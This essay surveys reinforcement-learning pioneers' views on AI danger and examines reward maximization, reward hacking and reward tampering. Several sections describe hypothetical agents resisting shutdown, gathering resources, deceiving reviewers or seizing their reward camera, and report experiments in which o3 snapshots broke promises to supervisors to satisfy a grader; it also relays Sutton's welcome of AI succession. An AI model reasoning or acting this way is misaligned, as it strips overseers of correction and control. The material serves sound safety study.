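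Barto and Sutton traced the problem to stories older than computers. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't stop it flooding the house. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the same point in the 1960s with "The Monkey's Paw", a story about a charm that grants wishes to the letter. Barto and Sutton concluded that designers must choose rewards with great care when an agent will act in the real world and people can't check its actions first or easily interrupt it. Engineers can limit the damage by adding hard constraints or making the agent avoid risk, among other methods, but Barto and Sutton still regarded the problem of matching an agent's goals to people's as unsolved.

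Barto and Sutton also worried about what agents do while they are still learning. An agent learns by trying things, some of which will be harmful. They wanted RL researchers to adapt the methods control engineers have long used to keep aircraft and chemical plants stable while an automatic controller adjusts itself, and they considered this one of the most pressing tasks in the field.

Despite these concerns, they thought the hazards of RL were not completely different from those engineers had already learned to manage, and that there were good reasons to expect the benefits of AI to outweigh the disruption. But they also thought developers were obliged to follow the best safety practices from similar technologies and to extend them.

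Sutton's talks since 2023 differ from his 2018 view in tone and partly in substance. In 2018 he treated a mismatch between an agent's goals and people's as a problem for researchers to solve, but in Toronto five years later he thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He also used to describe people as the designers of their future, and now says that succession by AI is inevitable and that people shouldn't expect much long-term control.

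Some of the difference between the 2018 textbook and Sutton's talks comes from the subject. Sutton and Barto had robots and power plants in mind when they wrote the textbook, and "control" in engineering means keeping a machine stable, which has little to do with governments controlling people. Sutton doesn't claim that today's self-driving cars should be citizens. We also can't tell which of the two cared more about those pages. Still, the textbook's reasoning about rewards applies however clever the agent is, and the worry about an agent that people can't easily interrupt applies more strongly to a superintelligence than to a power plant. The agents Sutton wants to build would never stop learning, so the risks of the learning period would never end. Sutton needs to explain why the 2018 problem goes away as agents become more capable, and in his talks he mostly offers the hope that they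 will find it natural to cooperate.

### How Silver's position has changed

David Silver has moved in roughly the opposite direction. In a February 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, he told the presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, that people might not need to find the right reward for intelligence to emerge. He suggested that almost any reward could produce amazing abilities if the environment is complex enough. He was comfortable with a future in which some AIs try to control satellites, others to sail boats and others to win at chess, each developing whatever abilities its goal requires.

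This sounds like Sutton's world of many agents with different goals, and it has a problem that Silver didn't raise in that exchange. If a reward for winning at chess can produce general intelligence, the resulting agent would still care only about chess. It could find uses for computing power and electricity that other people want, and it would have no reason of its own to leave them any. The choice of reward is therefore important if the claim that makes RL look promising is true.

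Silver signed the extinction statement fifteen months later. On the podcast again in April 2025, he described the two-level reward that he and Sutton had proposed. Fry asked what would happen if the goal were health and the system simply minimized the user's resting heart rate, which could fall to zero. Silver replied that people would give feedback at the level of the overall goal, and that a system which understood human distress would change its mixture of rewards once it started causing it. He said he did not "want to claim that we have the answers", and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

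The user's death is a good test of that reply, because a dead user can't give feedback. The scheme can correct mistakes that people notice, survive and can still complain about. These include a health assistant's excessive nagging and probably most of the errors a real assistant would make. The scheme works less well for sudden mistakes, or when a system can quiet complaints more easily than it can remove their cause. Silver and Sutton concede that their approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

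*Welcome to the Era of Experience* also discusses the dangers more frankly than Sutton usually does on stage. An agent that acts by itself for months gives people fewer chances to step in, so it requires "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make AI systems harder to interpret. The paper lists three possible benefits too: such agents could adapt when the world changes or people become unhappy, their rewards could be corrected by trial and error, and the slowness of real-world experiments might hold back runaway progress. The acknowledgements thank Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, among others, for comments.

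Sutton's name on this text is a little surprising, because on misalignment it reads more like Silver's view than his. In April 2025 the two proposed adjusting an agent's reward to "identify and correct any misalignment", but in Singapore that June, Sutton recommended leaving AIs alone and changing the world around them. The preprint is about "truly superhuman agents" and mentions no level of ability at which the corrections should stop. It therefore doesn't support the explanation that Sutton would correct a personal assistant's rewards but not a superintelligence's, though that would match his exception for self-driving cars.

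Critics have disputed whether the sketch would work. The forum essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will have more in common with Silver's game-playing systems than with language models, but "strenuously" disagrees that they know, even in outline, how to make such AI care about people.

### "Areas where mistakes are small"

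Silver gave his most practical advice on safety in September 2025 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual meeting of young researchers and prizewinners. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, describes a panel on which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad imagined an RL agent steering protons around the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. A person does this job now. An agent could learn it from experience, but a single error could send the beam off course and destroy part of the machine. "You don't really want to do that mistake twice," Åarrestad said.

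Silver agreed that reinforcement learning doesn't suit every problem. He recommended it "in areas where mistakes are small", so that the agent can learn from them to avoid big ones. He added, to laughter, that he wouldn't let an AI loose on nuclear arsenals.

The advice is sensible, and it matches what the textbook authors wanted for agents that learn in the physical world. But it assumes that small mistakes resemble large ones. That is true for a robot learning to stack boxes, because dropping a light box teaches it something about dropping a heavy one. Some of the mistakes that worry safety researchers, however, have no small version. An agent too weak to take control of its own reward can't make that mistake, so its good record can't show how it would behave once it was strong enough.

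Silver's own examples of useful agents don't all pass his test either. Bad advice about sleep is a small mistake, but he and Sutton also suggest a science agent whose reward depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the air. An agent that could change that level could make enormous mistakes, because the level would also fall if factories and farms stopped working. Presumably such an agent would propose experiments for people to approve, but then people would be judging its actions in advance, which Silver wants to reduce.

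### Building a superlearner

Since leaving DeepMind, Silver has had a chance to put his views into practice at Ineffable Intelligence. Most public information about his plans comes from his investors, who have an interest in making him look both brilliant and responsible.

Sonya Huang and her partner Alfred Lin announced Sequoia's investment in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining on human text and no imitation of people, in "a world built to teach it". Their evidence that this can work is AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned with no human games. By their figures, removing the human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. In the Elo system, a player who is 1,300 points weaker can expect a score of

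1 / (1 + 10^(1300/400)) ≈ 0.0006

per game, or about one win in 1,800. The rating rise is impressive, and it also shows how little a person, or even the earlier program, could do to check the newer one's moves.

Removing human data altogether goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where Silver and Sutton's favourite example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. They also warned that moving away from human data might make AI harder to interpret, and the superlearner would use none. It would have to learn from scratch what human distress looks like before it could respond to it. Mistakes would be safe in a simulated world, as Barto and Sutton noted about simulators in 2018, but a superlearner that designs medicines for people has to leave the simulation eventually.

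Huang and Lin don't mention safety, but *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, touches on it. Index reports that its partners "pushed hard on governance" and on Silver's long-term plans, and that he answered like someone who had spent a career thinking about almost nothing else, but it doesn't say what his answers were. It quotes Silver as saying that the company "should be representing the best of humanity, for humanity". That aim differs from Sutton's readiness to hand the future to designed successors, though few founders would tell an investor they had any other aim. The account is some evidence that Silver talks seriously about responsibility in private, but it describes no particular safeguard.

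In the abstract for *The Era of Experience*, a talk in Cambridge, Silver (2025) calls the move from human data to experience "inevitable". Sutton uses the same word about succession, but Silver applies it only to how AI will learn. His examples include DiscoRL, a system that discovered RL algorithms better than any that people had designed. This poses a difficulty for Sutton's argument that designers understand what they make, because machines would then be writing the learning rule too.

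Silver signed a warning about extinction and then started a company to build superintelligence. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also signed, and they kept building AI. The usual defence of doing both is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should build it first. Silver may believe this, or that the danger is real but small, or that his kind of AI will be safer than other people's. His statements are compatible with all three.

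### Hutter and Legg

Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, came to RL through mathematics and is best known for AIXI, a description of a perfect reward-maximizing agent. AIXI treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible model of its world. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations dominate. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across these possible worlds. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but its exact definition lets researchers study what an extremely capable RL agent would do.

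The answers can be unpleasant. Everitt and Hutter (2018) start from the common criticism that RL is inherently unsafe, and sort the sources of misalignment that critics have raised. Four of them are:

- Wireheading, in which the agent takes control of the reward signal itself and sets it to the maximum. The name comes from experiments in which animals with wires in their brains could stimulate themselves.
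- Delusion boxes, in which the agent leaves the reward system alone but tampers with its own senses. A robot rewarded for seeing a tidy room could tape a photograph of a tidy room over its camera.
- Misspecified reward functions, such as paying the vacuum cleaner by the gram.
- Distributional shift, in which an agent does well in the situations it trained on and goes wrong in different ones.

Everitt and Hutter then describe ways to remove the source of each problem, and combine them into high-level blueprints for an agent whose values match people's. They think RL agents go wrong for identifiable reasons that careful design could address. They are more worried than Sutton, but more hopeful than those who claim that RL is dangerous by nature. Their approach also relies on human designers to do work that Sutton would rather they gave up. Hutter has since co-written a gloomier analysis with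 Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, in which they argue formally that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with its own reward, with catastrophic results.

Shane Legg was Hutter's doctoral student before he co-founded DeepMind, where he is chief AGI scientist. He helped write the 2015 paper on the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen alone. He also worked on a 2017 paper, led by Paul Christiano, in which agents learned what to do from people who watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. The method suits goals that people recognize easily but can't write down as a formula, and it had a large effect on language models when developers later used it to train chatbots. Silver and Sutton think human ratings limit what an agent can discover, but researchers like Legg and Christiano saw them as a way to tell a machine what people want.

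Legg's view of language models seems to be the opposite of Sutton's. A July 2026 profile of the DeepMind ethicist Iason Gabriel, on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Legg expects the remaining gaps in today's large models to close within one to three years. The report is short and second-hand, so its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. Legg, who trusts language models to keep improving, and Silver, who thinks systems built on human data will hit a ceiling, both signed the extinction statement, so doubting language models doesn't make a researcher relaxed about AI.

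### Littman and the cost of experience

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, has worked on RL since the late 1980s, when he wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that he did not at first know the subject had a name. A colleague recognized it and invited Sutton to give a talk.

Littman shares much of Sutton's diagnosis. He doesn't think examples alone, however many, can teach AI to make the full range of decisions that survival requires. A system also has to face the outcomes of its choices. If the answer to a problem is seven, announcing "seven" isn't enough. Something good or bad has to follow so that the system can adjust.

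Littman is much less confident that current methods can do this outside a few convenient areas, for example in a robot that finds its way around somebody's house. They work in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, which easily provides real experience. Companies are trying to fill warehouses with robots that all learn at once, but he thinks this is too slow and involves too many special cases. He finds the amount of data today's systems need "exhausting" and thinks they are still far from what animals can do.

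Littman doesn't discuss extinction or succession in these remarks, but they bear on danger indirectly. If learning from experience in the physical world is as hard as he thinks, the agents that Barto and Silver worry about are further off than Silver's investors hope, and people have more time to prepare. Less reassuringly, Littman, who has worked in the field for almost forty years, also says that neural networks have made the old problems of RL "more solved in a practical sense" without making them better understood.

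The table sets these views beside Sutton's. A blank cell isn't evidence of a view either way.

| Person | Part in RL | View of language models | View of danger | View of succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Developed the general theory with Barto; co-wrote the textbook | A dead end | Fear is overblown; calls for safety lead to centralized control | Inevitable, and people should welcome it |
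| Andrew Barto | Developed the general theory with Sutton; co-wrote the textbook | With Sutton, dismissed ChatGPT as a route to general intelligence | Signed the extinction statement; says companies release AI without proper safeguards | |
| David Silver | Led work on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof; founded Ineffable Intelligence | Useful and broad, but human data sets a ceiling | Signed the extinction statement; would use RL where mistakes are small and correct rewards through feedback | |
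| Shane Legg | Co-founded DeepMind; worked on the Atari program and on learning from human preferences | Expects remaining gaps to close in one to three years (second-hand report) | Signed the extinction statement | |
| Marcus Hutter | Devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect RL agent | | RL agents can go wrong in several identifiable ways, which designers could try to remove; later co-wrote a more pessimistic argument | |
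| Michael Littman | RL researcher since the late 1980s | More examples alone won't be enough | | |

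## Whether maximizing reward is enough for intelligence, and what that implies for safety

Silver's remark that almost any reward could produce amazing abilities is a later, shorter version of an idea that Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote while he worked at DeepMind. They suggested that an agent maximizing even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would have to develop perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people call intelligence.

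*Reward is enough* is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, an older claim that Sutton stated in 2004. The reward hypothesis is that anything people mean by a goal or a purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. It is about what rewards can express, while *Reward is enough* is about what an agent would become by pursuing one. Someone could believe either claim without the other, because every goal might be expressible as a reward even if agents that pursue rewards never become very intelligent, and those agents might become very intelligent even if some goals can't be expressed that way.

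Relying on reward could be unsafe in two ways. If some goals can't be expressed as rewards, designers may be unable to tell an agent what people want. If pursuing a reward produces every ability that helps the agent get it, some of those abilities may be unwelcome.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. To stay fed, it needs perception to tell good nuts from bad ones, motor control to handle them, planning to choose where to hide them, and memory to find them again in winter. Social intelligence also helps it bluff about where the nuts are, since other squirrels steal. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. They think this explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. For instance, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten.

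They found evidence in Go, where researchers used to study openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills together.

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little, and they illustrate this with an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

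The claim that maximizing reward is enough for intelligence is partly true by definition. If an environment makes social skill necessary for the highest reward, an agent without social skill isn't maximizing reward. The rest is a conjecture by Silver and colleagues that agents that learn by trial and error will get close enough to the maximum in practice. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that it would fail in some artificial environments.

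The squirrel example is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks, because a squirrel doesn't learn everything from its own rewards. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn how. They treat evolution as another process that maximizes a reward, reproductive success. That's reasonable, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years, which is longer than anyone can spend training a robot.

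### Goals that no reward can express

Nobody can prove or disprove the reward hypothesis without first deciding what a goal is. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer who wants to give a task to a learning agent. The designer could list acceptable policies, rank policies, or rank sequences of events, and then try to express the task as a Markov reward, which depends only on what is happening now. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

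One of their examples is simple enough to prove here. Suppose a robot named Bob moves back and forth between two rooms forever, and its actions can't change that. On each visit it turns the light in that room on or off. Alice wants it to turn the light on in one room and off in the other, and she doesn't mind which room is lit.

Bob has four possible policies. Write (on, off) for the policy of turning the left light on and the right light off, and V for the total reward a policy earns. Let L be the total weight of Bob's visits to the left room, counting later visits for less, and R the same for the right room. L and R are the same for every policy, because Bob's actions don't affect where it goes. So

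V(on, off) = L × r(left, on) + R × r(right, off)

V(off, on) = L × r(left, off) + R × r(right, on)

V(on, on) = L × r(left, on) + R × r(right, on)

V(off, off) = L × r(left, off) + R × r(right, off)

Adding the values of the two policies Alice wants gives all four terms, each counted once. Adding the values of the two she doesn't want gives the same four terms. Therefore

V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off)

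Suppose Alice finds a reward that makes both of her policies optimal, each worth 10. They add up to 20, so the two bad policies must also add up to 20. Neither can be worth more than 10, the best possible value, so both are worth exactly 10. All four policies are then optimal, and Bob has no reason to prefer Alice's two. Requiring only that the good policies score higher than the bad ones also fails, because the good pair would then have the larger sum, and the two sums must be equal.

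The problem is that Bob can't remember what it did in the last room. If its state included that action, Alice could solve the problem by giving it a reward of 1 each time it does the opposite. Still, such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

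They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having any single reward that works in all of them. This result is more of a problem for agents that will operate in a big world, because Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will end up before she can choose his reward. Sutton argues for continual learning on the grounds that nobody can know that in advance.

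### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, went further and worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They treated a goal as a set of preferences over histories (everything an agent observes and does) and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward, together with a discount that may vary from event to event, can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

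- **Completeness:** given any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.
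- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the first four conditions famous in the 1940s as requirements for rational choice. These four are enough to give every history a score and to define reward as the change in score from one moment to the next, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth condition removes that dependence. Alice's task violates this condition because whether "on" is better than "off" in the right room depends on what Bob did in the left one, and multiplying the gap between the two options' scores by a factor from 0 to 1 can't reverse which is better.

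People can reasonably reject some of these conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosophical view that virtues such as justice and mercy may be impossible to compare, which is different from saying they are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about the hypothesis as a whole. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis can give an agent only goals whose values can always be compared on a common scale.

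Independence causes a more practical problem, because a common way of setting safety limits violates it. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximize one thing while keeping the average of another within a limit. In an example with made-up numbers, a self-driving taxi should save its passengers as much time as possible while staying within an energy budget on average. The fast route saves 10 minutes but uses one unit of energy more than the budget. The steady route saves 4 minutes and uses exactly the budget. The slow route saves no time and uses one unit less than the budget.

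The taxi should choose the steady route over the fast one, because the fast one exceeds the budget. But a coin flip between fast and slow stays within budget on average and saves 5 minutes, while a flip between steady and slow saves only 2, so the taxi should prefer the flip that includes the fast route. No single reward can produce both choices, because if the steady route scores higher than the fast one, the flip between steady and slow also scores higher than the flip between fast and slow.

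The goal "Be as useful as you can, but keep the average risk of harm below this level" has the same form. Engineers and regulators routinely set limits on average quantities. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply, perhaps rightly, that such goals are irrational and that a sensible designer would instead include a penalty for energy use or harm in the reward. Designers can also impose a limit from outside the reward, as Barto and Sutton suggested with hard constraints in 2018, but then the reward no longer contains the whole goal.

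### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues responded to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that reward drives intelligence but think an agent needs several separate rewards. They argue that animals have many drives that work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument isn't decisive, because Silver and colleagues could reply that a single reward can depend on how hungry or hurt the animal is.

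A better argument concerns compromises. Silver and colleagues say a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Suppose a taxi can score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, or 4 for each. Whatever weights the designer chooses, as long as they add up to 1, one of the extreme options scores at least 5 and the compromise always scores 4. A designer who wants the compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would work, so this is a limit on weighted sums and not on single numbers in general. But no single number can represent a ranking in which any gain in safety, however small, matters more than any gain in speed.

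Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger than their biological ones. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can switch to new priorities without learning from scratch, and after an accident people can see which trade-off caused it. The researchers propose that the agent learn good policies for many possible priorities, and that people choose the priorities and revise them when the results are bad. In their example, a parrot gets loose in a factory run by an AI that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the AI should ask a person or shut the factory down. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the AI should act and report what it did for people to review later. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, also makes this case to the AI safety community.

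The critics admit that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people who review it or be too complicated for them to follow. Silver and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. The two-level reward that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025 is a little closer to the critics' view because it combines several measurements, but the agent still maximizes one number.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the whole approach, tracing it to economists' picture of people as selfish maximizers and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour through reward and punishment. An idea's origins don't settle whether it's true, and Silver and colleagues had already answered the comparison with behaviourism by noting that an RL agent, unlike behaviourism's subjects, can build and use an internal state.

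### If every ability serves reward

Silver and colleagues presented the pebble collector as an encouraging example. Vamplew and colleagues thought it strikingly similar to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose job is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They were also concerned that Silver and colleagues' paper called for artificial general intelligence without mentioning safety.

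The similarity is to be expected. If an agent develops whatever abilities increase its reward, these should include protecting itself and gathering resources, because both help with nearly any goal. Suppose the pebble collector gathers one pebble a day and values each day's reward at 99% of the previous day's. Its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 pebbles. If someone is about to switch it off for good, that value falls to 0. If it spends five days hiding or arguing its way out, it gives up fewer than 5 pebbles and keeps more than 95, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if no one gave it a fear of death.

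Suppose it could spend 20 days persuading people to give it a van that would double the number of pebbles it collects each day. That plan is worth 0.99²⁰ × 200, or about 164 pebbles, so it should get the van. A much less patient collector, with a factor of 0.9, would skip the van, because the plan would be worth only about 2 pebbles, compared with 10 for carrying on. But it would still avoid being switched off, because collecting any pebbles is better than getting 0.

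Social skill develops in the same way. Silver and colleagues describe it as anticipating and influencing other agents to get more reward, and their examples include bluffing, hiding information and exploiting other agents' mistakes. Their kitchen robot, which is rewarded for cleanliness, learns to encourage young children to make less mess. It would have a reason to be kind to them only if kindness kept the kitchen clean.

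Sutton hopes AIs will find cooperation natural, but by the logic of "Reward is enough", which he co-wrote, they would cooperate only while doing so increased their reward. Greater intelligence wouldn't change this, because Silver and colleagues expect that maximizing reward can produce intelligence largely regardless of the goal.

Designers could reward the agent for people's approval, which Silver and colleagues allow. That would bring its goal much closer to what people want. But people sometimes approve of things that harm them, and the agent would be rewarded for those too.

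### Does training produce reward maximizers?

All of this assumes that an agent trained with reward will try to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who did his doctorate on RL theory, challenged that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that the network need not come to pursue it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are probably something like "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Because nothing in the network represented the button, the presses produce a robot that tends to tidy up. Later the robot may become clever enough to understand what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but it doesn't, because that would train it to press buttons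 instead of doing the tidying it has learned to pursue.

Turner used evolution to answer the objection that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for spreading genes, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They care about food, friends and children, which correlated with spreading genes. Vamplew and colleagues similarly observed that evolution tuned animals' drives without giving them reproduction as an explicit goal.

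Some RL theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that they don't apply to real agents because they require the agent to keep trying everything, which would soon destroy it in the real world. People can also know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and still never try it.

If Turner is right, the pebble collector might come to like pebbles, beaches or company, depending on what its training strengthened. That isn't necessarily safer, because a robot attached to tidying would still have a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner's explanation of why it leaves the reward button alone also implies that it has a reason to stop people from retraining it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that the AI would probably want control of the button for this reason.

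Turner's argument is also weakest for the agents Sutton wants to build. Turner wrote mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model, and accepted that AIXI maximizes reward by design. He suspected that the difference depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from searching through options when it acts. Silver and Sutton's agents would plan with a world model and compare actions by predicted reward, which puts them somewhere between the tidy robot and AIXI. Their learned reward predictions would still be approximate, so they might not pursue reward as single-mindedly as AIXI would.

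### What has happened since 2022

By 2025, language models trained with RL were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He said no in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass a test. A reward optimizer, as he defines it, would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He cited an Anthropic experiment that nudged a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

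He also conceded that he was wrong in 2022 to assume that an agent starts training with no idea of reward and would therefore develop other goals first. Before RL begins, language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward, including stories about AIs that crave it, and RL could strengthen those ideas from the start. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce one by itself.

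His readers disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought OpenAI's o3 model wanted to "solve the task", in a sense closer to the reward than to what its users intended. Another saw little practical difference between the two kinds of cheating, because a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied by mentioning continual learning, which could change that. This is a good point, because Sutton's agents would keep receiving reward for as long as they ran. Another reader thought it quite plausible that AIs would care about literal reward, because people get addicted to drugs.

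Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the concern beyond reward itself. An AI might pursue something closely tied to success in training, such as the reward for its current action alone. It might also want its developers to select and deploy it, even if that sometimes meant giving up reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test so far of whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers in training. Asking a model directly, or describing a grader in the prompt, doesn't work well because a clever model may realize it is being tested. The researchers therefore further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a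 grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders value. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They ran this on snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a training run without any safety training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. On trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more on average as training went on, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less. Højmark and colleagues checked the method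 on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or the company's leaders, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

These results count against Turner's picture but don't refute his prediction. Changing the late snapshot's beliefs about the grader changed what it did, so it had learned more than habits of finishing programming tasks. But Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, and it didn't give the models a chance to alter their own reward. The snapshots also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding by Anthropic that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, represents its grader internally, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward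 in training.

A model that does whatever its grader rewards and a model that does what people intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. This makes them hard to tell apart in safety tests, and training against a bad behaviour may teach the model only that this grader penalises it. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards would replace much of this grading with measurements of the world, but an agent could likewise pursue a good measurement instead of what people intend.

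## Whether agents that learn from experience are more dangerous than language models

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Language models are risky too, and developers already train them with a lot of RL, so the comparison is between systems that start from human text and systems that would learn mostly, or entirely, from their own actions. Hutter, who devised AIXI, co-wrote the most careful argument for fearing agents that learn from reward.

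### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made that argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). To make the designers' job as easy as possible, they begin by imagining a magic box that displays an accurate score, from 0 to 1, of how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The designers therefore don't have to decide what people value or turn it into a formula.

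The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to find out what its reward depends on. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two explanations that fit everything the agent has seen. One is that the reward is the number on the box, and the other is that it is the number the camera records. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which is right.

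The agent can test whether its reward comes from the number on the box or the number the camera records. It writes a different number on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, because the agent's program reads whatever the camera records, so the agent rejects the idea that reward comes from the box. Before the test it had a reason to make the world better, but now it has a reason to control the camera.

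Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to run. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the test costs one day's reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can show itself a 1 from then on and gain 0.4 a day. An agent with 1,000 days left that gives this explanation only a 1% chance can expect to gain

0.01 × 0.4 × 999 ≈ 4

from a test that costs 0.6. It should skip the test only if it puts the chance below about 0.15%, and an agent with ten years left should skip it only below about 0.04%. With ten days left, the expected gain is less than a tenth of the cost, so the agent shouldn't bother.

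Taping paper over a camera is harmless, but people who noticed would take the paper down or switch the agent off. The agent can't count on seeing a 1 for ever unless it can stop them. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account for general readers, adds that asteroids and cosmic rays could also damage the camera. The agent could always use more energy to make such accidents a little less likely, and it has no better use for energy, so it would compete with people for all of it, including what they need to grow food.

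This argument applies to Silver and Sutton's proposal even if the reward is well chosen. Their grounded rewards come from events in the world, which avoids the rater's prejudice, but an instrument still has to measure those events, such as a watch for heart rate or a sensor for carbon dioxide. A clever agent can tell the instrument from the thing it measures.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a partial remedy called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gives a low score to a plan to rewrite that function and then collect the maximum reward. This helps with an agent that might edit its own reward function, but it doesn't by itself stop an agent from leaving the function alone and feeding it false information.

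### Six assumptions and their objections

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne don't claim that every RL agent would behave like this. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions, and LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, a profile, explains that his research mostly aims to find agents that break them. Here are the assumptions with the main objection to each:

1. The agent thinks up explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would. A system trained for one narrow task might not need to, because habits would be enough. Cohen accepts this, but he thinks an agent doing varied and valuable work has to discover as it goes along what earns reward. Sutton has the same reason for wanting continual learning.
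2. The agent plans rationally and understands the value of finding things out. Cohen has himself designed an agent that doesn't always do so. It judges each action by the worst result it still finds plausible, and it asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. He doubts that developers would build one like it by accident.
3. The agent doesn't rule out the camera explanation from the start. A chess program probably would, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving a computer, a planet and people watching. But an agent that needs to understand cameras and computers for its work can add the theory at little cost. Designers might be able to make the camera explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like somebody to try.
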